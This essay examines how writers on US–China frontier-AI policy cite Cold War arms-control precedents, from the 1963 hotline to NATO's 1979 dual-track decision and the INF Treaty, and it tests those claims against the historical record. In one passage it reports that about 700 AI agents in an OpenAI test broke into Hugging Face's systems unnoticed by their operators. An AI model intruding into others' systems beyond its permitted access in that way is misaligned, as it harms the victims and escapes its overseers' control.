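# Cold War arms-control precedents in writing on US–China AI policy

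## Which Cold War agreements do AI strategists cite, and why now?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and also signed agreements about them. Some agreements capped the number of missiles, one abolished a whole class of them, and others only set up ways to talk in a crisis. Writers on US policy toward China now draw on these episodes when they discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some want the United States to build a lead, some want it to bargain with Beijing, and many want both. They tend to cite the same few cases: the Moscow hotline of 1963, the arms agreements of the 1970s, détente (the easing of US–Soviet tension in that decade, while the rivalry continued), and NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering talks.

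AI strategists usually cite a Cold War agreement as a precedent, to argue that it shows what a present policy would achieve. For example, a strategist who writes in a paper on AI that NATO deployed missiles in the 1980s and then got a treaty means that a similar policy would have a similar result today. A precedent claim can be wrong even when all its dates are correct, because it also asserts that one event caused another.

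### Hedging and arms control

Hedging means preparing to compete while offering to negotiate, because the rival's intentions are uncertain. A government that was sure of those intentions would see little point in doing both. The usual example is NATO's 1979 decision, in which the alliance announced a missile deployment and an offer of talks at the same time.

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on weapons or their use, whether or not those limits reduce the number of weapons. For example, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, held launchers at roughly the levels each side already had or was building. Arms-control agreements usually depend on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is complying.

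A confidence-building measure is a weaker, usually voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can do, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a US outlet for commentary on military affairs, bases its whole argument on the distinction between these measures and treaties that limit weapons. The arrangements that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 don't restrain anyone's AI development and include no enforcement or verification, so the essay compares them with the hotline, the 1972 agreement on naval incidents and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act rather than the missile treaties. That seems the right way to sort the cases, because a hotline's record is poor evidence about whether two rivals could agree to cap something they both want, just as the collapse of a missile treaty gives little reason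 to think a hotline would fail.

### The agreements in order

- 20 June 1963: Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link between the two capitals, the hotline.
- 26 May 1972: Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two products of SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1979. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.
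- 18 June 1979: Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings on long-range missile launchers and bombers. The US Senate never approved it.
- 12 December 1979: In the dual-track decision, NATO resolved to deploy 572 new US missiles in Western Europe and offered Moscow talks to limit such missiles.
- 8 December 1987: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. How far NATO's deployments brought it about is a matter of dispute. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.
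- 5 February 2026: New START, a treaty of 2010 that capped deployed US and Russian long-range warheads at 1,550 each, expired. No other treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

Writers looking for a precedent can use 1979 as an example of either bargaining or confrontation without getting a fact wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June. In December, NATO made its dual-track decision to deploy missiles, and later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, after which Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty. Writers can interpret the eight years between the dual-track decision and the INF Treaty just as freely, because the United States changed presidents once in that time and the Soviet Union changed leaders three times.

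The timing of the revival is also odd, because the Cold War agreements came back into discussion as New START, the last treaty in their line, lapsed. According to War on the Rocks, the end of New START suggests that the great powers have little interest in new arms control, and AI makes the task even harder because it has so many civilian uses and cheating would be difficult to detect.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

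The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, well before the alarms of 2026. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks the previous November. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi did affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is hard to classify because it concerns the use of a weapon, as arms control often does, but it came with no verification, and for Washington it restated a policy the Pentagon had published in 2022.

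Donald Trump returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, when he and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin talks on AI safety. Little happened for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. In July, during a test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face.

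At the end of that summer Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing the development of frontier AI, either by one developer alone or by agreement among several. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk quickly backed him. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said "You cannot do safety from second place" at a forum that month.

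Strategists who want to slow AI development and also stay ahead need to explain how the rival would come to slow down too. The US–Soviet record is the best-known set of cases in which two powers that distrusted each other reached agreements while still competing, which probably explains much of its appeal.

Neither government was clearly ready for such a bargain. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's advisers disagreed over whether to negotiate with China at all, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce a deal. Trump dismissed the growing concern over AI's dangers as a "hoax". The head of China's intelligence service published a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and one US official thought it accurately reflected private opinion in Xi's government. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank,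 called it "a huge leap" to infer from this that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit in September, though a week before the visit observers had doubted that even a preparatory meeting would take place. The American side proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described this as the countries' first AI dialogue, but the two had already held AI talks in Geneva.

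The summit ended on 25 September with two results. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term most specialists reserve for hypothetical systems that far surpass humans. The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two results but used the term "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI remained "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

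Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent had raised expectations nine days earlier by saying in a speech that the two sides would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. After the talks, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. On its face this goes well beyond the Lima sentence, which covered only nuclear use, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained it. The Chinese report, in the English wording quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*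 (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a vaguer statement, and one leader's proposal rather than an agreement.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At APEC that week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

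The dialogue between officials that the September texts promised is harder to trace. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. No second source confirms that date, though a caption in Caixin's 24 November commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the session as due that month. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at APEC. The article would probably not have described the dialogue this way if it had publicly met the week before, so the session is best treated as unconfirmed, with no known result.

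The incident channel lacked something more basic, an agreed definition of "incident". Before Shenzhen, the investor Stephen Wu had asked whether the text defined the term at all and who would staff each end of the line. At a Hong Kong forum in December, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, was still urging the two governments to align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report. Senior Chinese AI figures at the forum rejected the American appeals for pacing. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy.

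Officials and journalists have also been using Cold War language. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase with a long history in US–Soviet arms control. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted a declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin from the same day, which reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev issued in Geneva in 1985. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) used "detente" to describe relations after the summit, in an article about how new US curbs on AI chips might strain them.

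### How to test a precedent claim

Three questions apply to every precedent claim. Are the facts right? Did the cited cause produce the outcome? What did the author leave out?

Treaty texts and dates are usually enough to check an author's facts. Checking a claim about cause requires knowing what the other side's leaders wanted and feared when they decided, and what else was pushing them the same way. Evidence of their motives often comes from records that historians obtained decades later. Omissions are the hardest to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. An author may leave out the agreement's drawbacks, how long it lasted, or a similar episode that ended badly.

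Suppose an essayist writes, "In 1908 Norland doubled its fleet, and within a year its rival Sudmark signed a treaty limiting battleships. The United States should likewise double its computing power before it talks to China." Norland and Sudmark are imaginary. According to the naval registers, Norland's fleet grew by only a third, and the treaty came in 1911. The buildup did come before the treaty, but Sudmark's cabinet minutes show that its ministers had proposed a limit on battleships in 1907, before Norland laid down any new ships, because they could no longer pay for their own. The new ships may have hastened the treaty or delayed it, and the sequence alone cannot show which. The essayist also omits that Norland gave up its claim to a disputed island to get Sudmark's signature, and that both navies resumed building when the treaty lapsed four years later. In the full account, a rival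 short of money accepted a brief limit in return for a concession, and a reader could draw different advice for Washington from that.

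## How do AI proposals combine building a lead with an offer to negotiate?

Several AI strategists recommend that the United States first gain an advantage in AI and then negotiate with China, though few say so as bluntly as the essayist on Norland. They argue that a government has little reason to accept limits if it expects to win a race, but may accept them to avoid something worse if it expects to lose. A lead also allows time for safety work, since American companies that are two years ahead can spend part of that time on safety and still finish first.

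Instead of signing an agreement, a government that is losing can spend more, steal the leader's work, or attack before the lead becomes decisive. Strategists handle that risk in different ways, which affects when they would offer to negotiate and what they would do if Beijing refused.

### A deal once the race is won

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would build the lead first and offer to negotiate afterwards. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that superintelligence would bring a military advantage as lopsided as the US-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought this advantage might even allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively. He therefore wanted an alliance of democracies to hold a lead of about two years by building its computing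 centres in the United States and protecting its laboratories from Chinese spies. He also praised the US controls on chip exports already in place.

Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful". If a few months' lead could settle the contest for good, each government would have a strong reason to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. He says little about what would happen if China refused, because he expects its leaders to see that "their only option is to come to the table".

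Aschenbrenner's plan has two gaps. First, the most dangerous period comes before the offer, so Chinese leaders would have to go through it without knowing what terms they would get. Aschenbrenner predicts a strong temptation during this period to disable the other side's computing centres before anyone has a permanent lead, and his deal is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack. Second, once the United States could overpower China at will, only American goodwill would hold it to its pledge of non-interference, and Beijing would know that when deciding whether to wait.

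Aschenbrenner's main precedent is nuclear non-proliferation. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, and they agreed not to build weapons. American military power ultimately backed this system. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* also raised the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for talks on AI safety two or three years from now.

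Aschenbrenner gets the facts of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty right, but that bargain was not between a winner and its main rival. Washington and Moscow drafted the treaty together when the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads, and it let both keep their weapons. Most of the countries that gave something up had no bomb. Aschenbrenner would need China to give up the contest, and the treaty is poor evidence that a rival would do that.

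The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent that Aschenbrenner could have used. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that America would give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Moscow wanted the American bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Aschenbrenner could reply that the small American arsenal of 1946 could not have defeated the Soviet Union outright, whereas superintelligence could defeat China. That is a fair answer, but it makes his case depend on a forecast about future weapons, which the nuclear record does little to support.

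Aschenbrenner also mentions the arms control of the 1980s in a note, as a contrast with AI. He argues that those agreements were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building more. He thinks limits on AI would be more like disarmament to very low levels, where a secret crash programme could overturn the balance between the two sides. His reasoning holds up, though his dates are slightly off. The INF Treaty was the only agreement of the 1980s that cut US and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the first treaty to cut long-range ones came in 1991. Unusually among these writers, Aschenbrenner cites arms control to explain why he doesn't expect it to work for AI.

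Aschenbrenner's timing for the offer also depends on a lead that the United States doesn't have. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put China about six or seven months behind. It estimated that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Neither lead would be long enough for Aschenbrenner to make the offer.

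### Amodei from "entente" to pacing

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition.

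He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and hoped for an "eternal 1991". Neither is an arms agreement between rivals. Atoms for Peace mainly courted countries other than the Soviet Union, and 1991 is the year the Soviet Union dissolved. An American reader may take that date to mean a peaceful victory for democracy, but a Chinese official is unlikely to find it reassuring.

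In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall in 2026, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recounts a conversation in Beijing. He told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall overstated the delay, since the hotline and the first SALT agreements both came within ten years of the crisis. His counterpart had a better point. Americans usually cite these agreements for what they did while they were in force, but someone in Beijing may care more about what later happened to the Soviet Union.

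Amodei still favored a coalition of democracies in an essay he published earlier in 2026. He wanted democracies to share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, and he called for tighter chip controls, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, a technology news site. His company, Anthropic, made a similar argument in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028. It said that America and its allies were competing from "a position of great strength" and that their task was largely to avoid squandering it.

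By September, Amodei had come to think that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, both because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei adds that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing need not wait for the first two.

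Amodei now favours pacing AI development over the speed of 2024, but he still wants to preserve the lead. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He still supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures protect the lead while America slows down, so Washington could hardly trade them away in talks without losing that protection.

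Amodei gave the third step less attention in a sequel published on 30 November. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, along with independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These measures are all domestic. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in Common Dreams, quotes him repeating that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

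Two critics have asked how this sounds to the Chinese government. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but warns that putting it first reduces political room for manoeuvre. Falcucci would rather start from what both countries stand to lose, as he believes the SALT negotiators did, and he notes that Amodei himself mentioned SALT in the September essay.

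In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and he asks what China would do if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. That question is harder to answer, and it applies to everyone who wants to negotiate from strength, because a lead that frightens China into signing an agreement might also frighten it into acting recklessly.

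### A threat, a pause, or no deal at all

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, began as opponents of racing. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that matched one of OpenAI's best, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response was to collaborate. A month later they went further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), urging the two governments to back a joint laboratory. In that paper, they cited the nuclear arms race as one of several historic races with serious downsides.

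In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", describes a bargaining chip, a weapon or restriction that a government adopts or keeps partly so that it can trade it away in talks. The threat also makes the penalty for refusal fairly plain, which Aschenbrenner's plan doesn't.

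They predict that China will reject any slowdown that keeps it in second place forever, which is a problem for Amodei because he will accept a slowdown only if China does not get ahead. If both positions hold, a deal is possible only if the United States leads for a while and China can expect to catch up eventually, or if the threat is frightening enough to change China's mind. Amodei might accept the first kind of deal, since he wants the lead to get through a dangerous period, but he would have to say how long that period lasts.

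Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

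Lifland is unusually explicit about what should happen if China refuses a deal, and he would apply pressure only after a refusal. He wants an international deal because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would last. He also complains that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination and seems to think a domestic slowdown might be enough. The obvious risk of offering a deal before applying pressure is that China could use the pause to catch up and then refuse.

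The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that this worry may be exaggerated. Chinese companies learn a good deal by following American ones, so a slowdown in America would leave them with less to copy. Suppose copying gives China about six months of progress. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. On this account, Washington could slow down without a deal and wait for good terms. But China would have less reason to offer anything, since it might get the American slowdown without giving anything in return.

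### A threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after being attacked. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, any government that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

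This proposal relies mostly on pressure to achieve what others would achieve through an agreement. A country that refused to hold back would face sabotage. The proposal also calls for the United States to stay competitive in AI and chips, and for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by guarding chips and models much as governments guard nuclear material.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, because mutual assured destruction threatened retaliation after an attack, while Hendrycks and his co-authors propose threatening to attack a weapon that doesn't exist yet. A closer Cold War precedent involved China. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied attacking Chinese nuclear sites to prevent a first test and sounded out Moscow about acting together. They decided against it, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. The decision suggests that a government may not carry out a threat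 of sabotage even against a far weaker rival, though one case doesn't prove that such threats would fail.

### Where "dual-track" appears

Brundage and Werner (2025), who want less confrontation than most of the other writers, use the phrase closest to NATO's. In *America First Meets Safety First*, they call for "a dual-track strategy" that would continue the competition with China while cooperating on shared dangers. They argue that China will build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, because it has plenty of skilled engineers and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. They also don't think the United States can count on extra computing power to stay ahead, because it brings diminishing returns.

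Brundage and Werner would have America keep leading in AI and make its own systems more secure while offering to negotiate with China. Washington would assure Beijing that it has no plans to undermine Communist Party rule, and would work with China on guardrails against catastrophic harm. The two governments would verify their commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner want to begin now, before Beijing fully mobilises its industry for AI. They don't say what America should do if China declines.

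Brundage and Werner take nearly the opposite view of pressure from the argument from strength. They warn that if China's leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, China might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or build a data centre using five or ten gigawatts of power much faster than America could. They therefore want Washington to compete in a way that looks less threatening. NATO, by contrast, relied on its planned missiles to worry Moscow into bargaining.

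Brundage and Werner don't mention NATO or its 1979 decision, and neither does Aschenbrenner's chapter. "Dual-track" is a common policy term for doing two things at once, so Brundage and Werner may not have had NATO in mind. Other AI strategists may have made the comparison with 1979 explicitly, but we can't tell from these two texts.

The Cold War episodes these proposals do name are mostly cooperative. They cite US–Soviet arms-control agreements, joint support for non-proliferation, and hotlines, and they use the Cuban Missile Crisis as a warning. For verification, they recommend as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They cite the Space Race as an example of leading while including other countries, through bodies such as the satellite organisation Intelsat. Apart from the warning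 about Cuba, these examples support the offer to China but show little about how pressure might bring China to accept it.

### The number, the date and the trade

NATO's decision was much more specific than anything Brundage and Werner propose. The 572 missiles were to be 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, and NATO planned to have the first in place in late 1983. It also said it would review how many it needed based on what the talks achieved, so Moscow knew that an agreement could reduce the deployment.

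In its 1979 offer, NATO did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union would have to remove for NATO to cancel its planned deployment. Reagan proposed a specific exchange only in November 1981, when he offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its comparable land-based missiles. An AI strategist could reasonably cite 1979 as a precedent for announcing pressure and an offer together before settling the terms.

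Aschenbrenner gives a rough figure, a two-year lead, but nobody can count a lead the way they can count missiles. In the ChinaTalk estimates, China's distance behind America roughly doubles without the help it gets from following America. Amodei's figure of 60 to 90 days is precise, but it would bind American companies and put no pressure on China.

NATO set a fixed deadline, so Soviet leaders knew how long they had left to negotiate. None of these proposals gives China such a date. Aschenbrenner would wait until victory is clear, Brundage and Werner want to act before China mobilises, and Lifland would start as soon as possible. China's leaders would have to judge whether the United States was about to win, and they might judge wrongly or disagree that it was.

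More often, the proposals state a trade. Aschenbrenner offers non-interference and shared benefits in return for safety rules. Goldstein and Salib would exchange throttling for pacing. Their proposal is the closest of these to NATO's, since both would give up some pressure in return for a limit on the rival. Lifland proposes that both countries slow down, with an American effort to slow China as the alternative. Brundage and Werner want guardrails that protect both countries but don't name any American advantage that Washington would give up to get them, so they borrowed at most the phrase from NATO's 1979 dual-track decision.

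Computer chips would match the missiles better than any of these, because governments can count them and release them in batches. In December 2025 Trump decided to let China buy the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) thought the damage would be small if Washington limited the number sold and used each shipment as leverage. But he wrote that Trump seemed to have announced the sales without getting anything from China in return.

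The American offer of chips also loses value over time, whereas NATO's planned missiles became more worrying to Moscow as 1983 approached. The H200 was about 30 per cent more powerful than the best Chinese chip when Phillips-Robins wrote, but Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, expected to match it in late 2027. This is a reason to bargain early and counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to hold the offer back. Huawei would still have to produce its chips in large numbers, and Phillips-Robins doubted that it could match Nvidia's output.

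In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his administration tightened the controls again. The new rule covered overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it required licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. This combined pressure and talks in the same week, much as the strategists recommend. But according to *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, from GZERO Media, the administration was trying to calm a scandal over chip smuggling and Nvidia's chief executive, and it wrote the rule to avoid antagonising China too much. GZERO Media also expected Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. A president would find those harder to trade away than a rule his own officials had written. NATO, by contrast, had said from the start that a successful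 negotiation could change its plans.

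## Did deploying missiles produce the INF Treaty?

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States scrapped every Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missile it had sent to Europe, and in exchange the Soviet Union scrapped the missiles that had alarmed NATO. American writers draw opposite lessons from this exchange. Some say the Soviet Union bargained only because NATO had deployed its missiles. Others say the two leaders came to trust each other and removed a danger together.

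### One treaty, two lessons

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state when the United States left the treaty in 2019, makes the fullest recent case for deployment. In *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025), he argues that diplomacy succeeded only after NATO gave Moscow an unmistakable reason to negotiate. He cites George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, who said the Soviets would have no incentive to bargain seriously unless the West deployed. Ford adds that this approach "fails well" because the alliance still has its missiles if it gets no treaty.

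Ford denies that NATO built the missiles in order to bargain them away. According to a Brookings paper (2016), NATO wanted them either to gain leverage for a deal on lower numbers or, if no deal was possible, to fill a gap in its options for nuclear retaliation. On that account the missiles were only partly a bargaining chip, which probably helped NATO, because a threat is easier to believe when the government making it would be content to carry it out.

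In *How to Rebalance US Global Security Cheaply and Easily*, Blank and Huessy (2018) used the same history to argue for new American missiles aimed at Russia and China. They get the sequence broadly right, but they date the Soviet walkout from the talks to 1984 instead of November 1983, and they say Moscow had "multiple thousands" of its new missile when it had deployed about 400.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council, applied a version of this lesson to AI in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. He argues that no country trailing in a vital technology has ever accepted limits on it before concluding that it had lost the race. He thinks Gorbachev had reached that conclusion by 1987, because the Soviet Union could not afford to keep competing while American missile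 defence and precision weapons improved. He concludes that Washington should convince Beijing that it can't catch up, and expect a deal only after that.

Senator Bernie Sanders also cites Reagan and Gorbachev, to argue for talks now. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued in May 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Beijing, says the two leaders found a way to negotiate at the height of the Cold War. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Ten days later he called for a treaty with China that would do both. According to Common Dreams, he said that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated to prevent a nuclear war and that "Trump and Xi must do the same".

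Sanders doesn't explain how Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other enough to sign. Two scholars of diplomacy, Nicholas Wheeler in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) and Marcus Holmes in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), have tried to, and both give great weight to the leaders' meetings in person, beginning with the Geneva summit of November 1985. They argue that leaders who meet face to face can judge each other's intentions in ways they can't from letters and intelligence reports. Neither book is about AI, but both could support the case for Trump and Xi to meet more often.

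### From the SS-20 to the walkout

The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. It could hit any capital in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020) dates the first deployments to March 1976, while Cary's *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (2019) puts them in early 1977. By Cary's count, the Soviet Union had deployed nearly 400 before NATO installed any comparable missiles in Western Europe.

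Vitaly Kataev, who spent years in the Communist Party's defence-industry department, later told interviewers working for the Pentagon that a few party secretaries and the defence minister had approved the missile without expert advice, while the design bureaus and factories pushed hard for it. The decision he described was more haphazard than the plan to intimidate Europe that many in the West suspected. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, present his testimony as an example of weapons makers driving Soviet policy without anyone weighing the political consequences.

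In October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a London speech that the two superpowers' long-range arsenals now balanced each other, which made any imbalance within Europe more dangerous. He and others feared that an American president would not risk an American city to save a German one, and that the Soviet Union could exploit that doubt.

NATO responded with the dual-track decision of December 1979. It planned to deploy all the Pershing IIs in West Germany and the cruise missiles in Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Leonid Brezhnev had tried to prevent this in October by offering to reduce the medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed none. So the prospect of deployment had already shifted the Soviet position slightly.

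In November 1981 Reagan offered to trade the planned missiles for the Soviet ones, a proposal that became known as the "zero option". At the signing ceremony in 1987 he took credit for inventing it (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021), but officials in Bonn had circulated a zero option in September 1979. Cary, drawing on *The Euromissile Crisis and the End of the Cold War* (2015), edited by Leopoldo Nuti and colleagues, explains that the West German and Dutch governments wanted NATO to mention a zero option openly in the 1979 decision to calm opposition at home. The Carter administration refused because it feared that hopes of disarmament would stop the deployment.

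In October 1981 Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued that if the United States made a good try at the zero option and Moscow turned it down, the Europeans would have no alternative to accepting the new missiles. An official who saw an advantage in Soviet refusal therefore helped shape the proposal that became the treaty.

The negotiators in Geneva came closest to a compromise in July 1982, in what became known as the "walk in the woods". Paul Nitze, the American delegate, and Yuli Kvitsinsky, his Soviet counterpart, worked out a package while walking in the Jura mountains. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. The American launchers would carry 300 slow-flying cruise missiles, and the Soviet launchers would carry SS-20s with a total of 225 warheads. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would hold its SS-20s in Asia at 90.

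Both governments rejected the package. Washington was unwilling to give up the Pershing II, the weapon Moscow feared most. The episode complicates both lessons. The threat of deployment had led a Soviet negotiator to consider deep cuts, but the American government refused the deal that included them. The rapport between Nitze and Kvitsinsky was not enough to win either government's approval.

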